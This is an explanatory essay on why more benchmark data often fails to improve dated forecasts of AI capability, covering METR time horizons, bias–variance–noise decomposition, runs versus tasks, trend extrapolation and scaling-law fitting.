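# When more benchmark data stops improving a dated forecast of AI capability

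## Dated forecasts and their sources of error

A dated forecast of AI capability is a claim that AI systems will reach a stated level of capability by or around a stated date. Some are expert judgements. Many others rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The forecaster fits a curve to the scores of successive AI models and extends it until it meets a threshold. More scores make the date more accurate up to a point, but more scores of the same sort do little to correct the errors that can arise because the benchmark measures the wrong thing, the curve has the wrong shape, or progress speeds up or slows down after the forecaster has drawn the curve.

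### From scores to a date

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes the usual method as selecting an indicator, estimating how fast it changes and solving for the date at which it crosses a threshold. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do without human help. They measured the length of software task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled human needs. They assembled 170 tasks, ranging from choices between file names that take a few seconds to programming projects that take many hours. They timed human professionals on most of the tasks and had 12 frontier models (the most capable of their day, released between 2019 and 2025) attempt each task about eight times.

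Kwa and colleagues reduced each model's results to one number, its time horizon, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that number against the model's release date. The line implies a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They set the threshold at one month of human work, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees begin to produce value for a company at around that point.

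OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of 167 hours is about 257 times longer, or eight doublings. At the doubling time of 218 days that Kwa and colleagues use for this illustration, eight doublings take 4.8 years from o1's release. Their full fit predicted a 167-hour horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

A forecaster can also fit scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of time, and then forecast how compute will grow. This method requires models with public figures for both score and compute. Costa found both a compute estimate and a METR horizon for only seven of the 62 systems he selected.

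Costa also lists what a single score depends on besides the model: the benchmark and its version, the prompt or agent software around the model, the computing budget for each answer, the judge that scores it, and the date of the test. A change in any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### The time horizon and the capabilities index

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

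p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that a given model completes a given task, t is the time the task takes a skilled human, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with an h of two hours and a β of 1 has a predicted 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of 1 or somewhat less. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

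The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model and does not require timing humans on tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It models each benchmark score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. It estimates all of these together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both models' tests. Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a difference of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon.

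### Sampling variance, systematic bias and future noise

Sampling variance is how much forecasts would vary across different samples of runs, tasks or models. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which redraws the tasks and runs at random many times and recomputes the horizon each time. In a January note on the metric's limits (METR, 2026), one of the metric's main developers treats this wide interval as real uncertainty and cannot tell whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

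Systematic bias is the average error that remains however much data of the same kind a forecaster adds. Until March 2026, METR's fitting code contained a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the estimated 50% horizons of strong models. METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Another thousand attempts at the same tasks would not have corrected the bias, because the same code would have processed them.

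Future noise is the unpredictable movement of the trend after the forecast origin, the date on which someone makes the forecast. For example, Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the capability of frontier models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line ran slightly too low. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived just then, and every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose roughly the worst origin available, so the size of this miss doesn't show how large misses usually are.

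A backtest fits a method to data up to a past date and compares the forecast with what followed. It should use only data that was available at that date, which is harder than it looks. Epoch AI fits all the scores in its index jointly, so a benchmark result from 2025 can shift the value of a model from 2023. A strict backtest therefore has to recompute the index from the results that existed by the forecast date.

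A miss in a backtest is also not enough to identify its cause. Using later data, Ho and colleagues estimate that progress accelerated in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year, some months before their September forecast origin. If they are right, part of the miss was bias, because a single straight line was already the wrong curve by then.

### How an error in level becomes an error in date

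A benchmark result can be wrong by so many points, or by some factor, and a forecaster needs to know what that costs in days. The conversion is a division:

error in date = error in level ÷ slope of the trend

If every time horizon on the trend line is too high by a factor f, the forecast date is too early by log₂ f doubling times. A factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, which is 207 days on the 2019–2025 fit of Kwa and colleagues and 89 days on the fit to models since 2024 in the table that METR (2026) published with its enlarged task suite in January. For capability scores, the shift in the date is the error in the score divided by the trend's yearly increase. Ho and colleagues measure a frontier trend of 0.55 units a year, so an error of 0.2 units, about the spread among their ten best models, shifts the date by a little over four months. These calculations assume that the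 whole line is too high or too low, and an error in one model among a dozen moves the line less.

Some errors in level are far larger than a factor of two. METR's January note reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter (5.3 to 6.6 doublings) on visual computer use, where a model has to navigate a screen, than on software tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends across domains. If the doubling time of 207 days also holds for screen work, using the software date as the forecast for screen work will make it three to nearly four years too early. Adding more software tasks to the benchmark would not reduce that error.

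An error in the slope, unlike an error in the current horizon, shifts the forecast date further with every doubling still to come. In the o1 example, halving the horizon delays the one-month threshold by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years. The slope is better known than the horizon, however, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises the horizons of all models together and doesn't change the slope much.

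### What "more data" can mean

People who call for more data may have any of six things in mind.

- More runs per task. A benchmark run is one attempt by one model at one task, and METR makes six to eight per task. Extra runs average out luck within a task, but there may be little luck to average: METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied only on the rest. Nor do runs remove effects of the test set-up. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, phrasing, system prompts and sampling settings shift scores systematically, so repeating a run under one prompt repeats the shift.
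- More tasks. In January 2026 METR went from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 tasks of eight hours or longer to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.
- More models. Each one adds a point to the trend line. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because only seven frontier models lay behind it. Here the supply depends on what developers release and on which releases METR has time to test.
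- More training-compute points. Such a point is one trained model with known training compute and a measured score or loss (its error in predicting text), and researchers use these points to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the score or loss from the model's size, data or compute. Ho and colleagues had three families of Meta's Llama models with four models each. Depending on the family, the compute needed for a given capability fell by anything from a factor of 1, which is no fall at all, to a factor of 50 a year.
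- More benchmarks. These widen the range of skills and difficulty, provided that someone can link them, that is, put their scores on a common scale. Counting them is a poor guide to how much they add. Ho and colleagues note that if they split one benchmark into two similar halves, their method would in effect give it double weight, without a single new answer.
- More years of record. Models from 2023 and 2024 alone gave Kwa and colleagues a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars, and the 2024 models alone gave about three. So they wrote 66 tasks that take humans between one and 30 seconds, short enough for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to complete some of them, and extended the record back to 2019.

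None of the six has to include a new human timing, even though the time horizon is based on human timings. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and the other 26 have estimated times. METR acknowledged in its January note that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. The same error would affect the result for each new model that attempts those tasks.

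Whether more data would improve a dated forecast therefore depends on which part of the forecast's error is largest and whether the data reduces that part. The answer can differ for two readings from the same chart. In its post on modelling assumptions, METR identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty in a single model's horizon, often a factor of two in either direction. More tasks would help there. For the date when models reach a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to the gap between test tasks and real work, neither of which is covered by their two-year interval.

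Since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. A model at 16 hours needs 3.4 more doublings to reach 167 hours, which would take about ten months at 89 days per doubling and 23 months at 207. A factor-of-two error in the starting level shifts the forecast date by three to seven months, while the choice between the two doubling times shifts it by thirteen. Longer tasks would reduce the error in the starting level, but the choice of doubling time depends mostly on which past years a forecaster expects the coming years to resemble.

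## What theory says about which errors shrink

The squares of the three kinds of forecast error add up to the square of the total error. When one error is much larger than another, reducing the smaller one therefore barely changes the total. Short formulas give the size of each error for a given amount of data, but each relies on assumptions that benchmark data can violate.

### How the error divides

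Let Y be the date on which models reach the threshold, and let F be the forecast of that date. Let μ be the best forecast anyone could make from what had happened by the forecast origin. F would come out differently with another sample of runs, tasks or models, so write F̄ for its average over all the samples the forecaster might have drawn. The miss then splits into three pieces:

Y − F = (Y − μ) + (μ − F̄) + (F̄ − F)

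These are future noise, bias and the luck of the sample. Squaring the sum gives three squares and three cross products, and the cross products average to zero. The noise Y − μ has a mean of zero and doesn't depend on which sample the forecaster drew, while F̄ − F averages to zero over samples by definition. What remains is:

expected squared error = bias² + sampling variance + future noise

The last term, the noise, is the variance of Y around μ. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, prove the same identity for a value forecast at any distance ahead. In their proof, the noise term averages over the possible futures that follow a given past, the variance term averages over the data sets that might have shaped the fit, and a final average is taken over the possible pasts. Someone forecasting AI capability has only one past, one data set and, eventually,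 one outcome, so a forecast that gets the date right may do so because a bias and a surprise happened to cancel.

The identity requires that future surprises be independent of the sample and that the average squared error be finite. It doesn't require a straight trend or bell-shaped errors. For a forecast date, the average squared error is infinite if some samples would give a flat trend, because a flat trend implies that models never reach the threshold. This is one reason theorists usually work with the error in the level on a fixed date. A forecaster can then divide that error by the slope of the trend to estimate the error in the date.

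Wolff and colleagues also split the bias into two parts. The first is the distance from the best possible forecast to the best curve in the chosen family, which remains however much data is added. The second is the distance from that curve to the average fit on a limited sample, which more data can reduce. Their analysis covers errors from choosing the wrong family of curves, but not errors from a flawed measure. If the forecast is for the date when models can do a month of real work, but every observation comes from tidy test tasks, the average fit can settle on the wrong date even when the family of curves is right.

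Biases add with their signs before the total is squared, so opposite biases partly cancel. Suppose a wrong curve makes a forecast ten months too late and a flawed measure makes it eight months too early. The net bias is two months. Fixing only the measure would raise the net bias to ten months.

### A bias of nine months

Ignoring future noise, a forecast with a bias of 9 months and a sampling error of 12 months has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of √(81 + 144) = 15 months. Four times as much independent data halves the sampling error to 6 months and reduces the total to 10.8 months. Sixteen times as much reduces the total to 9.5 months, but no amount of data can reduce it below the 9-month bias.

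The first quadrupling of the data therefore cuts the total error by 4.2 months and the second by 1.3, and all further data can cut it by only half a month more. But reducing the bias helps more once there is more data. Halving the bias to 4.5 months at the start lowers the total error by 2.2 months, from 15 to 12.8, while halving it with sixteen times the data lowers the total by 4.1 months, from 9.5 to 5.4.

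All of this assumes that the observations are independent. Suppose a quarter of the sampling variance of 144 comes from something that every observation shares, such as a single prompt or a single set of human timings. More data of the same kind does not reduce those 36 units. Quadrupling the data gives a total error of 12 months instead of 10.8, and the floor rises from 9 months to 10.8.

Shared influences of this kind are common in benchmarks. For example, several questions may refer to the same passage, so a model that misreads it gets them all wrong. According to *statistical approach to model evals*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, standard errors that account for such clusters can be over three times as large on popular benchmarks as those that treat every question as independent. Tripling the standard error multiplies the variance by nine, so 900 questions clustered this way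 carry about as much information as 100 independent ones.

### Tasks and runs

For a benchmark score, the sampling variance has a simple form. Suppose that someone draws T tasks at random from a large pool of similar tasks, and that a model attempts each of them R times. The model has some chance p of completing each task. The variance of these chances from task to task is the task variance. A single attempt at a task also succeeds or fails at random, with variance p(1 − p), and the average of this over all tasks is the run variance. The variance of the model's overall score is then:

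(task variance)/T + (run variance)/(TR)

More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs per task reduce only the second, which comes from run variance. For illustration, a model that succeeds on about 72% of attempts could have a task variance of 0.12 and a run variance of 0.08. With 100 tasks, the standard error of its score would be 4.5 percentage points with one run per task, 3.6 with eight runs and 3.5 with infinitely many. Running 800 different tasks once each would take as many attempts as running 100 tasks eight times, but the standard error would be 1.6 points.

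Statisticians have long made this split, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to language model evaluations. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances on one benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of automatically judged programming exercises, and had each model attempt every problem five times under each of two prompts. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model whose results varied most between runs. The illustrative values above also give 23%, so they overstate the benefit of repetition for a typical model in this group.

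Repeating the runs helped so little because, on about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. The result may not carry over to other settings, because Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) and their benchmark had few problems of middling difficulty for any given model. A higher temperature or more such problems would leave more random variation for repeated runs to average out.

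Whether task variance adds to the error depends on what the score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the task variance term, which comes first in the formula, drops out, and more runs reduce the error toward zero. A dated forecast nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because it is meant to predict when AI systems will be able to do a kind of task, not only the particular tasks in the benchmark.

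Mixing up the two can give an interval of the wrong width. Zhou and colleagues found that treating five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 separate problems gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves. With intervals suited to new problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking.

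If a forecaster keeps the same tasks for years, task variance behaves like bias, because neither further runs nor further models average it away.

Repeating runs matters more for estimating the gap between two models than for estimating one model's score. If both models attempt the same tasks, the difficulty they share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, but the randomness of their runs doesn't. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise was typically larger than task noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the task part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software problems, the task part was about a sixth of the run part.

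Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem, a tester who compares just the overall scores can distinguish a model that scores 50% from another model only if they differ by at least about 11 points. Comparing the models' answers problem by problem and averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

The slope of a capability trend consists of differences between models, so this cancellation weakens the case for adding tasks instead of runs. But it depends on the same tasks being hard for the models compared. That is probably much less true of GPT-2 and GPT-5 than of two versions of one model, so errors should cancel less in a six-year trend than in Wang's closest pairs.

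The variance formula holds for any number of tasks, provided that they are independent draws from the pool and that runs are independent once the task is given. Adding and subtracting about twice the standard error to get a 95% interval also relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that such intervals are usually much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The example with 100 tasks is in that range.

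### Extending a line

Scores become a forecast when someone fits a line and extends it. Suppose that n models came out at times x₁ to xₙ, with average x̄, and that the logarithms of their time horizons scatter around a straight line with variance s². At a future time x*, the fitted line has the variance:

s²[1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

The first term comes from uncertainty in the height of the line at its midpoint. The second comes from uncertainty in the slope, which has variance s²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² and adds more error the farther the forecast is from the midpoint. The second term dominates when the forecast is well beyond the data. The sum in its denominator grows most when a new model is near either end of the record, and barely changes when it is near the middle.

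For n evenly spaced models over a span of L years, the sum of squared deviations of the release dates from their mean is roughly nL²/12. Doubling the number of models within the span about doubles this sum, and doubling the span with the same number of models quadruples it. For a forecast three years after the latest model, seven models at half-year intervals over the past three years give the line a standard error of 1.74s, where s is the residual standard deviation. Adding six models in the gaps reduces it to 1.36s. If the original seven had come out over six years instead, the standard error would be 1.20s, even though the midpoint would be a year and a half further from the target. Getting below 1.20s with a three-year span would take 18 models.

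Kwa and colleagues extended their record back to GPT-2 by writing tasks short enough for it. For a given forecast origin, a record can only be extended backwards in time, and doing so makes the forecast depend more on the assumption that old and new models lie on the same straight line.

Suppose that the scatter s is half a doubling of the time horizon, and that the pace of progress rises by 0.1 doublings per year each year, so the true trend curves upwards. Wrongly assuming a constant pace and fitting a straight line will then give a forecast that is too low three years after the latest model. All figures below are in doublings.

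| Record behind the line | Sampling error | Shortfall from the wrong curve | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 models over 3 years | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| 13 models over 3 years | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| 7 models over 6 years | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.71 |

Adding the six extra models does not change the shortfall. The six-year record has the smallest sampling error but the largest total error, because its line averages in earlier years, when progress was slower. If the trend had no curvature, the six-year record would have had the smallest total error of the three.

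The formula also assumes that the models scatter independently and equally widely around the line, which is doubtful when one developer releases several versions of the same model. It gives only the uncertainty of the line, and predicting a single future model adds another s² to the variance because that model will scatter around the line too. The same formula applies to lines that relate scores to training compute, with the logarithm of compute in place of time, but a dated forecast then also includes the error in the forecast of compute.

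### A trend that wanders

A regression on time assumes that an unusually good year doesn't affect later ones. The next model is as likely to fall below the trend line as above it, and with unlimited data we could estimate the line exactly. But an unexpected advance in technology may become the base for the next year's work, and then the trend never returns to the old line.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model this as a random walk with drift. They worked with the costs of technologies, not with AI. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n, and the next year starts from wherever this one ended:

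y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and adds τ times this estimate to the latest value, to forecast τ years ahead. Two things can go wrong. The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and its error counts τ times over, which contributes K²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast. The τ shocks still to come contribute K²τ. In the simple uncorrelated case, the error variance is therefore:

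K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is future noise and the second is sampling variance. They are equal when the record is as long as the forecast distance, and future noise is larger when the record is longer. For a forecast three years ahead with six past changes, the bracket is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. An endless record would reduce it to 3 and lower the root-mean-square error by only about 18%.

In this model, the average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by m, because the values in between cancel out. Results from the middle of the record help the forecaster estimate K, and so decide how wide an interval to draw, but they don't improve the forecast. In a regression, by contrast, extra points in the middle help a little.

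Waiting a year for new data reduces the error more than adding a year of old data. One more old observation takes m from 6 to 7 and cuts the root-mean-square error by 2.4%. If the forecaster waits a year and forecasts the same target date, m also becomes 7, but τ falls from 3 to 2, and the error drops by 24%. Most of that gain comes from a shock that has already happened, so the forecaster no longer has to predict it.

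The formula applies when K is known. A forecaster who estimates K from the same m changes will often underestimate it, and the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.67 for six changes.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, many industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. Starting from each possible past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the simple model underestimated the squared errors by about a factor of two.

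They traced the gap to shocks that are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so they let each year's change include a share θ of the previous year's shock. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all forecast distances, and the spread of the errors then fitted the predicted distribution. For the forecast three years ahead with six past changes, this correction raises the root-mean-square error by about 25% for the same K. With the correction, an endless record would cut the error by 17%, almost the same share as without it.

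The value of θ is less certain than the fit suggests. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave 0.25, but Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the errors they were trying to explain. They say they cannot tell whether the model has the right form. They also kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the full record. Nobody could have made that selection at the time of the early forecasts, and it probably makes the results look better than they should.

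In their data, errors fell as m rose from 4 to 16, roughly as they would if drift and volatility stayed constant, so the longest record gave the best forecasts. This is evidence that drift was stable in the costs of 53 technologies, some of them over many decades. It is weak evidence that drift is stable in AI capability, where Ho and colleagues found that the pace about doubled in 2024. If the drift changes, old observations bias the forecast, as in the table above.

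A second model does not necessarily add independent information either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, with forecasts from Wright's law, in which costs fall with cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts' errors had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging the forecasts would have reduced the error very little.

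### When another batch is worth collecting

The formulas lead to a simple stopping rule. Estimate D, the variance that the next batch of data would remove, and U, the squared error that no amount of data of that kind can remove. U includes the squared bias, the future noise and any sampling variance from another source. The next batch can lower the root-mean-square error by at most

1 − 1/√(1 + D/U)

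When D is a tenth of U, this is less than 5%. A forecaster who considers 5% too small to justify more data can stop there.

In the example with a bias of 9 months, U is 81. The first quadrupling of the data cuts the sampling variance from 144 to 36, so D is 108, which is more than U, and the batch is clearly worth collecting. The second quadrupling cuts the variance by 27, a third of U. The third cuts it by 6.75, a twelfth of U, and lowers the root-mean-square error from 9.5 months to 9.1, so that batch is not worth collecting by the 5% standard.

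The rule also applies to runs and tasks. With 100 tasks and the illustrative variances, going from one run to two removes 4 squared points of variance, while the 12 from the choice of tasks remain. Going from eight runs to sixteen removes only half a squared point, which reduces the score's standard error by about 2%. When a bias or future noise also affects the forecast, U is larger and the case for more runs is even weaker.

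Costs shift the balance, because a new task with a reliable scoring method usually costs far more than another run. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per task that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget:

R = √[(run variance × cost of a task)/(task variance × cost of a run)]

If a new task costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per task is about eight with the illustrative variances and about five with the variances that Zhou and colleagues measured. The exact number matters little, since they calculate that five runs per task would widen the interval by only 1.3% if tasks were ten times as expensive as assumed, and by 9% if they were ten times as cheap. Running some tasks at least twice is still worthwhile, because run variance cannot be separated from task variance when every task has only one run.

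The stopping rule holds only if the new data is independent of the old. If the two share a prompt, a set of timings or a family of models, D is smaller than the formulas imply. The rule also applies only to more data of the same kind. Tasks from a new domain, or a second set of human timings, may reduce the bias itself, and the forecaster should then include that reduction in D.

U is harder to estimate than D. A bootstrap cannot estimate the bias, because it redraws the same data and fits the same curve each time. The forecaster has to estimate it from audits of the benchmark, other plausible curves or the errors of earlier forecasts, and may be able to subtract part of the bias if those errors were consistent. A rough estimate is still useful, because doubling the bias brings the stopping point forward by only one quadrupling of the data. If the bias in the example were 18 months instead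 of 9, U would be 324, and the second quadrupling would already remove an amount equal to only a twelfth of U.

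## What extra training-compute points add

Researchers who train their own models can measure forecast errors that a forecaster working with released models has to guess. Released models differ in architecture, training text and much else. Researchers can hold all of that fixed and vary only the number of training runs, the range of compute they cover or the formula fitted to them. They can then train a larger model and measure how far off the forecast was.

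Most of these experiments forecast loss, using a formula that became standard after a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

L is the loss of a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) after training on T tokens (words or fragments of words). The two fractions shrink as the model and its training text grow. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from their training runs. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times T, so they can also use the formula to find the best split between a larger model and more text for a given amount of compute, and the lowest loss that compute can achieve.

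### What published models showed

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the losses of 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, using the smaller models in a family to predict the largest. They concluded that a forecaster can usually expect an error of about 4% of the loss at best, partly because retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. For comparison, assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18%.

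All else being equal, larger models gave better forecasts than smaller ones. But runs differ so much by chance that several small models sometimes improved the forecast more than one large one. In families with few models, a single outlier could ruin the forecast, and using more compute did not reliably reduce the error.

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, add points with little extra compute. Choshen and colleagues found that including them improved the forecasts substantially, as long as they discarded roughly the first 10% of each run. They could generally estimate a model's final loss after about a third of its training. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, because they share its settings and random start.

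Predictions were also more accurate when the starting model was closer in size to the target. One test used a single model from Meta's OPT family to predict the 175-billion-parameter version, with the effect of model size taken from another family. The error was 37% starting from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion.

### Hundreds of settings for each model size

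Some of the noise in small models may come from poor tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, each about twice as large as the last. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters, and kept the largest for the final test. They trained every model on 32 tokens per parameter, so the largest model had eight times as many parameters as the largest one used in the fit and took about 64 times as much compute to train.

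Each run used a random setting of seven hyperparameters, which are choices such as the learning rate and the batch size that a developer makes before training. Lourie and colleagues tried between 826 and 934 settings at each of the four small sizes and fitted the formula to the best losses. They then repeated the fit with fewer settings:

| Settings per model size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
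| 16 | Too noisy for a reliable estimate |
| 64 | Law clearly visible, but weak when extended |
| 256 | Accurate forecast of the 268-million-parameter models |

With the full search, their forecasts for the largest size missed by about 0.0045 bits per character, the unit in which they measured loss.

Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. The chance that four random settings all fall outside that range is 72% at the smaller size and 27% at the larger. At the smaller size, the chance is still 27% with 16 settings but falls below 1% with 64.

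Apart from random noise, the best of a few settings can only be worse than the best possible one, so poor tuning always makes the measured loss too high. This is a bias, and training more sizes with 16 settings each would only add more points that are too high. More settings per size do reduce it. According to the theory that Lourie and colleagues use, the expected gap between the best of M runs and the best possible loss shrinks as:

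M^(−2/γ)

Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of independent adjustments that still matter near the optimum. Quadrupling the number of runs divides the gap to the optimum by 4 when γ is 2 and by 16 when γ is 1. It would only halve an ordinary sampling error. Matching the gap that 100 runs leave when γ is 2 takes 14 runs when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3.

In their experiments γ fell towards 1 as models grew, so the smallest models need the most runs but use the least compute per run. The compute for a single run at one billion parameters is enough for 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. However, the formula understates how many runs are needed, because it leaves out random noise between runs and counts only runs near the optimum. At the smallest sizes, only 7 or 8% of runs were near the optimum, so getting 100 of them means training more than 1,200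 models.

The quality of each point mattered too. Gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of training, which is standard practice for finished models, cut the squared error of the test forecast by 98%. Lourie and colleagues' predictions also improved noticeably when they dropped the two shortest of their eight training lengths, because short runs fit the formula badly. How they counted parameters, which researchers have long debated, made little difference.

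### Errors at the ends of the range

Even with good tuning, a scaling law becomes unreliable far beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four small sizes and fitted the formula to each sample. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther out. Far beyond the data, the two fractions in the formula are close to zero, so the forecast is almost entirely the floor, E. The small models' losses are far above the floor and provide little information about its value, so the estimates of E varied widely from sample to sample.

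Assuming a shared floor or separate floors can change which design appears better. One comparison tested two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal signals. When each design's floor was estimated separately, the one that had done worse in the tests appeared to win eventually, at sizes beyond any trained, but it stayed behind when the two were assumed to share a floor. None of the runs could show which assumption was right.

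In an appendix, they work out how an error at one size affects the forecast. If the floor is known, fitting a scaling law amounts to fitting a straight line to logarithms, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values. The weights follow from the regression formula for extending a line. For four evenly spaced sizes, they are:

| Target | Smallest size | Second | Third | Largest size |
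|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step beyond the largest | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three steps beyond | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

If the measured loss at the largest size is 1% too high, the forecast one step further is also 1% too high, and the forecast three steps further is 1.6% too high. The same error at the smallest size makes those forecasts about 0.5% and 1.1% too low. An error at either end tilts the line, while an error near the middle mostly moves it up or down. Because small models are the hardest to tune, their losses are the most likely to be too high, which makes the line too steep and the forecast for large models too optimistic.

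Lourie and colleagues use these weights to divide a fixed compute budget among the sizes. They choose the number of runs at each size so that the last unit of compute reduces the forecast's error equally everywhere. If the random settings produce a similar spread of losses at every size, the best number of runs depends on the size's weight w, the cost c of one run and γ:

runs ∝ (w × Γ(1 + 2/γ)/(γ × λ × c))^(γ/(γ + 2))

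The formula uses the absolute value of w, Γ is the gamma function (its value here is 1 when γ is 2, and 2 when γ is 1), and λ is set so that total compute matches the budget. In their example, each run takes four times as much compute as a run at the next size down, γ is 2 for the two smaller sizes and 1 for the two larger, and the target is one step beyond the largest. A budget equal to about 940 runs of the smallest model would then cover roughly 89 runs at the smallest size, 1 at the second, 13 at the third and 10 at the largest, with those last 10 using 68% of the compute.

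They have not yet tried this plan in an experiment. It also relies heavily on the curve being right. The second size gets a single run because its weight in a straight-line forecast is zero. But a researcher who uses almost no compute in the middle of the range has little chance of noticing if the true relation bends.

### The same runs with a different formula

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the choice of curve directly. In the Chinchilla formula, extra training text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. They found that larger models gain more from extra text, and added one exponent, k, to allow for this:

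L = E + (A/N^α + B/T^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the two main sets of training runs, the best fit had a k between 0.31 and 0.45.

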